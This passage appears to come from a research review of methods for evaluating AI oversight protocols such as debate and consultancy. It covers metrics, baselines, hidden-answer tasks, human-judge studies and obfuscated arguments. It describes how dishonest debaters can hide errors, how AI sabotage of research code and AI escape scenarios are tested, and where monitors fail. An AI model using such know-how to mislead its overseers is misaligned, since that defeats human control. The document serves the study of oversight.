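Proposer accuracy has its own weaknesses. If the experimenters check only final answers, as is usual in mathematics, flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer gets full marks. Researchers also often report the peak accuracy of a training run, but a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when the peak occurred. Reporting the accuracy at the end of training, or the whole curve, gives a better idea of what such a developer would get.

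It is also hard to tell whether a gain is large without knowing how much improvement was possible. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure called performance gap recovered. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker model, and trained another copy of the strong model on the correct labels to estimate the best it could do. Written out, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the measure is:

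performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak supervisor's own accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and "strong ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as the copy trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. With an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80%.

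The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a test on school mathematics in which the weak model scored 11.6% and the ceiling was 12.6%. A gain of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, would count as recovering half the gap. On another task in the same comparison, the weak model scored 89.4%, above the ceiling of 89.1%, so the measure had no valid value.

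Researchers also choose different floors, and two legitimate choices can give different scores for the same experiment. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training recovered 45% of the gap. Their floor is the peak accuracy of a proposer trained without a critic (72.6%), so the score measures what the critic added. Debate reached 74.7%, and training on correct answers reached 77.3%. The original definition uses the weak judge's accuracy as the floor, and the judge model scored 66.7% when asked to solve the problems itself. With that floor, debate recovered 76% of the gap and training without a critic recovered 56%. These scores measure how far each trained model got beyond its judge.

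### Baselines

The simplest baseline is the same judge answering alone. On reading tasks, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this baseline both with and without access to the article. Debate beat the judge without the article for all but the weakest judge, but it never matched the judge who could read the article. Beating a judge who hasn't seen the article is a weak test, because almost any accurate quotation from it would help.

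When nothing is hidden from the judge, the judge answering alone is a much harder baseline to beat. On such tasks, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after judging a debate between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no detectable gain. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone.

**Random consultancy.** Most debate experiments have used a baseline that is easy to beat, in which a single consultant argues for a randomly assigned answer. In every debate the judge hears a case for the right answer, but in half of the consultancies the judge hears only a case for the wrong one. A judge who believed every consultant would be 50% accurate, even if they could answer 80% of the questions correctly alone.

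Even a moderate tendency to agree with the consultant limits how accurate a judge can be. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time. Since the consultant is right only half the time, the judge must be wrong in at least 22% of cases, so its accuracy can't exceed 78% however good the arguments are. They also report that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which would limit accuracy to about 60%. Arnesen and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning their judge on human verdicts. Without a step like this, debate can outscore consultancy because the judge is agreeable, even if the debaters' arguments don't help.

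Random consultancy is still a reasonable stress test, because it shows what happens when a persuasive model is often wrong.

**Open consultancy.** The consultant chooses which answer to argue for, so it is never forced to lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy as its main baseline for this reason. But it brings back OpenTrust's weakness, because a judge who always agrees will be as accurate as the consultant. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions in reading tasks, 84% in text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, and 71% in tasks with images.

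They therefore split the results by whether the stronger model had chosen correctly. In open consultancy, judges did well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong. With an opponent, judges did a little worse when the chosen answer was right but much better when it was wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this improvement. Suppose a consultant is right on 88 of 100 questions, and the judge accepts 98% of its right answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones. The judge is 88.6% accurate. If adding an opponent changes these rates to 93% and 50%, accuracy falls to 87.8%, although the judge catches two and a half times as many errors.

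This split has one complication. A model tends to choose wrongly on harder questions, so the judge's poor results there partly reflect the questions.

**Double consultancy.** To find out why debate beats random consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines in which the judge sees both sides but the sides don't respond to each other. They tested small language models, trained to persuade, on difficult questions about stories that the judge couldn't read.

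| Protocol | What the judge receives | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer, right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Debate beats double consultancy by only two points, and rebuttal may not explain even that gap, because single-round debates with no chance to reply were just as accurate. The gap could instead come from training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone. Researchers who compared debate only with single consultancy could easily have credited all nine points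 to rebuttal.

One baseline for debate is a single model that uses the same number of tokens. Debates use more computation than a single answer, and a model often does better with more computation even without an opponent. Huang and colleagues, cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that discussion among models was no better at reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Those discussions had no weaker judge, so the result doesn't transfer directly to oversight, but it shows why the control is necessary. An evaluator can count every token the debaters produce, including hidden reasoning, and let one model use as many to solve the problem several times or check its own solution. Best-of-N experiments need the same control.

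A second independent consultant is a partial substitute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes one in preliminary tests to match the computation debate uses to generate answers.

### Extrapolating to stronger players

These scores describe existing players. To estimate how a protocol would do with stronger ones, researchers plot a score against the players' ability and check whether the score rises with ability.

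Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure ability by the expected agent score. If a player argues for the true answer with probability *q*, then:

expected agent score = *q* log *t* + (1 − *q*) log *f*

They can set *q* to one half, as when experimenters assign the answers at random, or let it depend on the incentive. If it depends on the incentive, the odds of arguing truthfully are *e* raised to the agent score difference divided by β, where a smaller β means the player follows the incentive more closely. With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 from the earlier example, a player with β = 1 would argue for the truth 57% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 would do so 95% of the time. If lying scored higher, players would be more likely to lie than to argue truthfully, especially those with a small β.

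In their experiment, players with higher expected scores also had a larger agent score difference in debate, which the researchers took as a sign that debate would keep rewarding honesty as models improve. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the upward trend is built into the measures. In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, both measures depend on the single number *t*, and with the researchers' setting of β = 1, they rise together whenever *t* is above one half.

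The other trends are hard to believe. The protocol in which the judge reads a single argument had the steepest slope, 12.1, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 for debate. For consultancy, the slope ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 depending on the number of turns and who spoke first. Each slope is based on only five player configurations.

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by their results against each other, are another measure of ability. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the right and the wrong answer. All five debaters they rated were more persuasive when arguing for the right one. But this advantage was not clearly larger for stronger debaters, and judge accuracy rose only slightly with debater strength.

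A rating also depends on the judge that decides the games. Arnesen and colleagues compared how well their players did with the judge used in training and with GPT-4o as the judge. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, probably because the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one judge. A consultant's rating with one judge may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive it would be with another.

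Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict oversight across a larger gap. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an adversary. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer. The other two involve finding a backdoor in computer code and stopping a fictional AI system from escaping. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating as overseer, *E*ₒ, and as adversary, *E*ₐ:

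P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₐ − *E*ₒ)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary would win one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating these game ratings to each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard they used as a proxy for general ability. In debate, stronger models made better judges, while the debaters' rating as adversaries stayed flat. A flat rating is expected when the same model argues both sides, since a better liar then faces a better honest opponent. In the code game, ability helped the adversary more than the overseer.

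They used these lines to calculate the chance of overseeing a model 400 general points stronger than the strongest model that people already trust. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each newly checked model helps to check a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. Debate's lead is mostly an artefact of the scoring, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

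The 400-point estimates also go beyond the data. The models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from 1103 to 1377, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines would continue without levelling off. The debate results come from 20 questions in each of four datasets, and on one of those datasets neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. The adversaries were prompted rather than trained to deceive, because the researchers couldn't fine-tune many of the models. Training an adversary to deceive could change its line as well as its position on that line.

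## Choosing tasks whose answers are hidden from the judge

Almost all of these scores need an answer key that the experimenter hides from the judge, who has to work out the answer with help from players who know more. The difference in knowledge between the judge and the players stands in for the gap between people and AI systems that know more or reason better than people do.

Debate helps little when the debaters have no advantage over the judge. Before Khan and colleagues chose story questions, they had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten public benchmarks. On nine of them, the judge was less accurate than a single GPT-4 using the best of several ordinary prompting methods.

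Researchers create the gap in five main ways, none of which reproduces the whole problem. They hide a text from the judge, use a weaker model as the judge, give tools only to the players, have non-experts judge questions that experts can answer, or plant flaws in sound work.

### A text only the debaters can read

In the story experiments, the judge cannot see the story. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. The answers can therefore be found in the text, but only by reading it carefully. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge rarely helps. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

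A long enough debate would reveal the whole story to the judge, who would then know as much as the debaters. Michael and colleagues therefore limited quotations to about 1.8% of an average story per round and subtracted a small penalty from the judge's score for each extra round. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

Hiding a text also lets experimenters use the strongest available model as the judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge was right 48% of the time without reading the story, 76% after a debate, and 92.5% when it could read the full story.

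That last figure also shows the main weakness of this design. The judge lacked information rather than ability, so giving the judge the story removed most of the difficulty. Someone overseeing a more capable AI system might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Michael and colleagues' judges could understand a quotation as soon as they saw it, and the software guaranteed that it was genuine, but no similar tool can guarantee that a difficult inference is valid.

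Some knowledge can't be quoted. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) imagine a debate about which word is most likely to come next in a document. A model may pick the right word without being able to state the statistical patterns behind its choice. If another word is easier to defend, debate training could reward the model for choosing that one instead. Questions about stories are a poor test of this problem because debaters can usually quote the evidence that settles them.

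Hiding information from the judge is still a realistic model of some oversight, because people who supervise an AI agent through a long task won't read everything it does. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, suggests building tests in which the judge sees only some of an agent's actions.

### Weaker judges and better-equipped players

An experimenter can instead show everyone the same material and use a less capable model as the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in much of their 2024 study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and the consultant. The judges are people without expertise in the subject and eight other models, ranging from GPT-5.2 to open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One advantage is that the debaters can also exceed the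 judge in skills such as persuasion, which stay equal when the experimenter only hides a text.

The size of the gap is harder to control. The same study infers it from benchmark scores and describes it as largest for the people and the open models. But a model with lower overall scores may still know the answer to a particular question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate didn't help judges who could already classify solutions as well as the critic. Recchia and colleagues suggest choosing the judge separately for each dataset, so that a model bad at finding flaws in that dataset judges models that are good at it.

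A judge can also be too weak to benefit from a debate. In Khan and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Claude 2 did no better judging GPT-4 debaters than answering alone. The researchers suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. In informal tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the GPT-4 debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively. Later models have done better in debates without hidden information, but an evaluator should still check that the debaters know the answers and that the judge can use their arguments.

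Even a well-chosen weak model may make different mistakes than a person would. It has probably learned from much of the same text as the debaters and may share their blind spots. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their experiments, where the judge and critic always came from the same model family.

Giving tools only to the players makes the source of the gap easier to identify, because the same model can play with and without the tool. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator for mathematics problems to some players but not to the judge. The problems were at grade-school level, so the calculator probably didn't create much of a gap. A judge could also understand its output and check it with another calculator. Like a hidden text, the tool gives the players something the judge lacks but doesn't make them better at reasoning.

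### Experts above the model, non-experts below it

Sandwiching uses existing differences in ability between people. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, proposed it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment with it in 2022. Researchers choose a subject in which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers check the results against the experts' answers. For example, people without medical training could question a model about a diagnosis, and doctors could then grade their conclusion.

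This imitates a lack of ability better than hiding a story from the judge does, because a debater can't give the judge years of medical training in a quotation. The judge may misunderstand the evidence, fail to see why it matters, or not know what to ask.

However, sandwiching works only while the experts know more than the model, and researchers are most concerned about what happens when experts no longer do. Subjects in which experts have this advantage are also becoming rarer. In early 2025, Recchia and colleagues found that experts still outperformed the best models on some of the study's combinations of task and dataset, and models have improved considerably since.

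### Flaws planted in sound work

Experimenters can also introduce an error into correct work and ask the judge whether the result is sound. They know the answer because they know what they changed. Recchia and colleagues used this method for part of *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. They prompted models to add flaws to solutions, and experts reviewed the results and rewrote some. For other flawed solutions, they selected mistakes the models had made on their own.

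The same approach can work for a whole research project. An existing test set, Auditing Sabotage Bench, uses code from nine pieces of AI safety research, and the task is to tell whether each codebase is genuine or subtly sabotaged. People do poorly at this. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza et al., November 2026) tested whether debate would help a model judge and found little or no benefit over a judge working alone.

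When they divided the search among many agents, each investigating a different possible kind of sabotage, the judge's AUROC rose by about 0.09, which was within the noise. AUROC is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The work is still in progress.

Debate may have done poorly because the judge mainly needed help with searching. In a story debate, both debaters can find the decisive passage, and the judge needs them to quote it. In a large codebase, the judge can already see everything, and a debater can't point out a change that it hasn't found. Dividing the search should help, but the gain is so uncertain that it only weakly supports this explanation.

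Planted flaws also differ from the errors an AI system would make on its own. They include only the kinds of error that the experimenters thought of or that the models they prompted produced. *FindTheFlaws* concentrates on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so it provides little evidence about smaller ones. Editing finished work may also leave an inconsistency that reveals the flaw, whereas an AI system trying to mislead could design the whole project to support the deception.

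### Wrong labels, saturation and contamination

Even a well-designed gap is of little use if the answer key is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that machine-generated labels were often incorrect, so they abandoned three datasets (BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math) and corrected many labels in a fourth.

Wrong labels make a protocol look less useful than it is. Suppose there are two possible answers and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong at random. Then:

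measured difference in accuracy = (1 − 2*e*) × true difference in accuracy

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true difference of ten percentage points between two protocols will appear as eight. In practice, errors are probably more common on difficult questions, where an honest debater may notice something the person who wrote the label missed. If the judge agrees with the debater, the correct verdict counts as a mistake.

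In the story experiment, bad questions contributed to 13% of the debates that judges got wrong. Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so on an ambiguous question, the judge had to guess what the writer was thinking, a skill that has no use when someone asks their own question.

Stricter selection can reduce the number of wrong labels. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and considered it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers with limited time got it right. For experiments with people, they could use only one question per story, leaving 200. Questions selected this way have unusually clear answers, unlike much of the work that needs oversight.

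A dataset is **saturated** when models answer almost all of it correctly. Elasky and colleagues dropped ZebraLogic, ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+ because their models already scored as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. The effect of saturation depends on the protocol and on which model has saturated the dataset. If the experimenters assign the answers to the debaters, it helps if the debaters know which answer is right, but the judge must not. If a proposer writes its own solutions and is always right, the critic has no errors to find.

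A dataset can become saturated quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests whether models can find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the version of the test with one error per paper. The lowest price of a system that could find half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. If an evaluator chose a cheap model as the weak judge, its successor might therefore be able to find the errors without the debate.

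**Contamination.** A model judge may have seen the questions, the answers or the hidden text during training. Khan and colleagues checked for this by asking judges to choose an answer without reading any arguments. The model scored 48%, no better than guessing between two answers, so there was no sign that it remembered the stories. People scored 60%, but on only 24 questions, so they could have been lucky, or the wording of the answers may have given something away. The check can't rule out all contamination, because a quotation in the debate might remind a model of a story that the question alone did not.

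### A right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose a proof contains an error in step seven. The critic objects to step three, which is correct, and the judge rejects the proof. An evaluator who scores only the verdict will count this as a success. If the verdict is also used as a training reward, the critic learns to make spurious objections.

Recchia and colleagues point out that most oversight experiments check only whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution. The experts who annotated *FindTheFlaws* marked or described the errors, so an evaluator can also check whether the judge or the critic found them. In mathematics, the PRM800K dataset provides 800,000 human labels for individual steps of model-written solutions.

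An evaluator can also compare the debaters' objections with the experts' notes to help explain why a protocol does worse on harder questions. The judge may find both sides harder to follow but not favour the dishonest one. Or debaters on both sides may be making more misleading claims because the truth no longer gives them much advantage. Judge accuracy could fall by the same amount in both cases, but only the second suggests that training would make debaters less honest.

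The comparison isn't always simple, because two people can describe the same error differently and the experts may have missed an error. A person therefore needs to check at least the objections that don't match the experts' findings.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

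Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor, has any prime factors. The honest debater can show that it does by using a test that doesn't identify the factors. In a slightly simplified version of the dishonest reply, the other debater splits the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, where one of its factors must lie, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a prime factor. The claim is false for one of the ranges, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could identify the right range every time could factor the number.

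The prime-counting debate proposed in 2018 avoided this problem by assuming that the opponent had unlimited computing power and could always identify the wrong half. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can trust only claims that the debaters have enough computing resources to verify. In the terms of the 2018 theorem, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time judge using random numbers can check a written proof.

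A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument will probably miss a single error. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random gives a 2% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would pass every check, so the judge usually can't tell the two apart. The honest debater can't ask the judge to distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics problems, two had reached about 30 claims each before they were half finished.

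They don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. They worried more about the physics questions, for which they could build dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

Later theoretical work has solved part of the problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced a protocol for arguments that remain valid when a few of their steps are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on it with a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. In the latter paper's example, Alice's claim is true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. She says that two-thirds do. If her claim is false, at most half of the papers are sound and support it, so at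 least a quarter of those she counts do not. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the papers she counts at random and has at least a 25% chance of exposing her.

If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper would overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses even if every paper is sound. The protocol therefore cannot establish true claims that have only fragile arguments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can handle the same arguments with fundamentally less work if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers.

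Ordinary question sets rarely test for obfuscated arguments. Researchers choose questions with clear answers, so a well-informed person can usually say what is wrong with the alternative. A short story is also easy to search, so the honest debater can find the passage that refutes a false claim. Word limits leave little room for a long argument. Khan and colleagues, for example, allowed 900 words for a whole debate. Among the debates that judges got wrong in the story experiment, Michael and colleagues marked only 4% as difficult for an attentive judge to follow. A protocol could do well on such questions and still fail on longer arguments.

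UK AISI has asked researchers to build a dataset of questions on which a dishonest AI system could succeed with this strategy. The experimenter would need to know the right answer, and ideally the location of the flaw, while neither debater could find it. Cryptography is one way to do this, since the experimenter can multiply two large primes and keep the primes secret, but Barnes and Christiano's doubts about the factoring example would apply too. The dataset would also need updating, because a stronger honest debater might find flaws that earlier ones couldn't. UK AISI separately asks for realistic tasks on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse, which would make saturation less likely.

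### When there is no answer to hide

All five ways of creating a gap require someone to know the answer, but the tasks that most need oversight often have no answer key. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent has to make many choices with several reasonable options, and even an expert would find the finished project hard to judge. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether their results on mathematics, code and logic apply to designing experiments or deciding what to research. An evaluator can test a protocol on tasks with known answers, but needs a further assumption to apply the result to tasks without them.

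One candidate is to assume that human judges answer incorrectly on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, as Irving (2025) proposes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Nobody has to know which questions those are. In the proposed protocol, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of the possible questions with whatever he likes. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors.

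Irving points out that the choice of the distribution of questions is critical. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that all fall within that 1%. The human error rate in the debate could then be far higher than 1%.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the post. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify. Dai replied that many of the questions that matter have no correct answers to compare with the human ones, so it is unclear how an experiment could establish ε.

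Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's changes. Suppose that in place of a person, the judge consults an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob could change all the relevant ones without exceeding his limit. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her case without the oracle.

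Irving answered the question about ε with two suggestions, but did not address the analogy. When a larger team with more expertise and time can answer more accurately, its answers provide some evidence about the error rate of ordinary judges. This also requires knowing μ, which Irving concedes is hard. Comparing ordinary judges with the larger team would reveal mistakes from haste or ignorance, but not mistakes that the team makes too.

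The other suggestion is to increase ε until the AI system can no longer make progress on the work developers need, such as AI safety research, and then reduce it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". It would give developers as large a margin for human error as the work allowed, but they wouldn't know whether people's actual error rate fell within it.

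## Running a study with human judges

An evaluator who has questions with hidden answers still needs someone to judge the exchanges. In most studies with human judges, the experimenters recruit and train the judges, record what each judge believes beforehand, assign a protocol, run the exchange, and record the verdict and the judge's confidence. A mistake at any of these steps can make a protocol look better or worse than it is. Most studies have been small because paying judges is expensive.

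### Results since 2022

The earliest of these studies found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who had not read the whole text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

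The sandwiching experiment that Bowman and colleagues ran the same year was more encouraging. On exam questions and on questions about long stories, people working with a language model did better than people alone or the model alone.

Debate first helped human judges in Michael and colleagues' 2023 story experiment. Khan and colleagues then used language models as debaters, and another model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved from stories to claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second.

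The baseline in all of these comparisons was random consultancy.

| Study | Judges | Verdicts (consultancy, debate) | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human players | 19 people who also debated | 96, 154 | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 players | From the same group | 76, 87 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 paid annotators | 953 in all | 78% | 88% |
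| Rahman and colleagues | 68 online participants | 448, 448 | 60% | 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 172 online participants | 80, 92 | 49% | 58% |

Debate is nine or ten percentage points ahead in four of the five rows, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because random consultancy is easy to beat. The gap in the last row could also easily be due to chance (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.24). That study's main evidence is that judges improved on their earlier answers after a debate but not after a consultancy.

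It isn't clear why the 2022 debates failed. The judges in those studies only read the arguments, but Khan and colleagues found that judges who only read did as well as judges who could ask questions. The debaters, the number of rounds and the quality of the evidence all differed between the studies, so any of these could explain the different results.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no public test in which any oversight protocol beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a frontier model. That comparison is closer to ordinary use than the ones in the table.

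### Recruiting and training judges

The judges in these studies differed widely. Michael and colleagues used 12 undergraduates from a university debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience of legal argument. All of them also worked as debaters, so unlike ordinary judges, they knew from practice how a dishonest debater tries to win.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 after a trial. They selected judges on agreement with other judges and on the quality of written explanations, rather than on correct answers, which would have required an answer key that a developer wouldn't have. The 88% accuracy with debate therefore applies to selected and trained judges, and an untrained volunteer might do worse.

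The choice of judges can matter as much as the choice of protocol. In the story experiment, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of human debates, and the two best were right in all 36 that they judged. Some of this spread is luck, since each person judged few debates. But if an evaluator used one group of judges for debate and another for consultancy, a difference in the judges' skill could easily produce a ten-point gap in accuracy.

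Paid participants don't always do the task as intended. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* began with about 690 people recruited online and kept 507 across five experiments. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and removed others at random to balance the groups. If a tiring protocol makes more people fail the attention check, its remaining judges will be unusually attentive, so an evaluator should report exclusions separately for each protocol. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions over several weeks. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of their paper, mentions that the rules allowed substitutes and that at least one participant passed the work to someone else.

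A developer would probably give this work to professionals who know the subject, do such work every day and have to answer for their mistakes. They might catch errors that a freelancer misses. They might also trust the model more, since even highly trained judges may assume that the system they are evaluating is very competent, as Recchia and colleagues point out. None of these experiments used professional overseers, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

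Judges also need practice, and experimenters have to decide whether to tell them when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues revealed the answer after every session so that judges would correct their mistakes quickly, because they had a limited budget and hoped to see how debate works between skilled people. Khan and colleagues gave their judges five weeks of practice on seven batches of questions, with no feedback after the initial training, so that judges would not keep learning during the test. Giving feedback shows what a protocol might achieve with experienced judges, while withholding it is closer to real oversight, where nobody knows the answer.

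### Recording beliefs before the exchange

Some judges will already know the answer, and some will believe the wrong one. An experimenter can measure this by having a separate group answer without help, as Khan and colleagues did. Asking each judge for an answer before and after the exchange is more informative, because it shows how many judges the exchange corrected and how many it misled.

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. For each claim, a judge answered true or false and gave a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o in the role of debaters or consultant, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy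 sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions.

People with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers tested whether the benefit differed between the two groups and got a p-value of 0.13, so the study doesn't establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

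*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* asked judges about a general belief as well as the specific claim. For instance, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also misjudge a claim about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each judge then saw one debate or one consultancy, argued by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate corrected 20.7% of the judges and misled 4.3%, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy corrected 20.0% and misled 22.5%, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

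Judges who began with the false general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of the debate group's 16-point gain may be regression to the mean, because the group was ten points less accurate than the consultancy group before either had seen an argument. People were choosing between two claims about an unfamiliar subject, so many of the first answers must have been guesses, and a group that guesses unusually badly will tend to do better when asked again. An evaluator could measure this effect with a control group that answers twice and reads something irrelevant in between.

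Asking beforehand may also change the result, because people who have committed to an answer may want to defend it. Skipping the first question for a random subset of judges would show whether this happens.

The same study tested whether a debate changes more than one belief. Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judged a different claim about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the claim they had just read about. But their accuracy wasn't significantly better than chance (the confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%), so the effect may not carry over to other claims at all.

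### Assigning protocols and running the exchange

Random assignment only works if the conditions are otherwise alike. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, because the researchers adjusted it during the study. Better pay might have attracted different people or made them try harder. Running all conditions at the same time, for the same pay, would rule out both effects.

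The evaluator also has to choose between many judges who each give one verdict and a few who each give many. With fewer judges, the experimenters can train each one properly and compare how the same person does under each protocol, but one session can affect the next. For example, a judge who has just caught a consultant lying may be too suspicious of an honest debater. Randomizing the order of the protocols spreads such effects evenly among them, and comparing early sessions with late ones shows how large the effects are.

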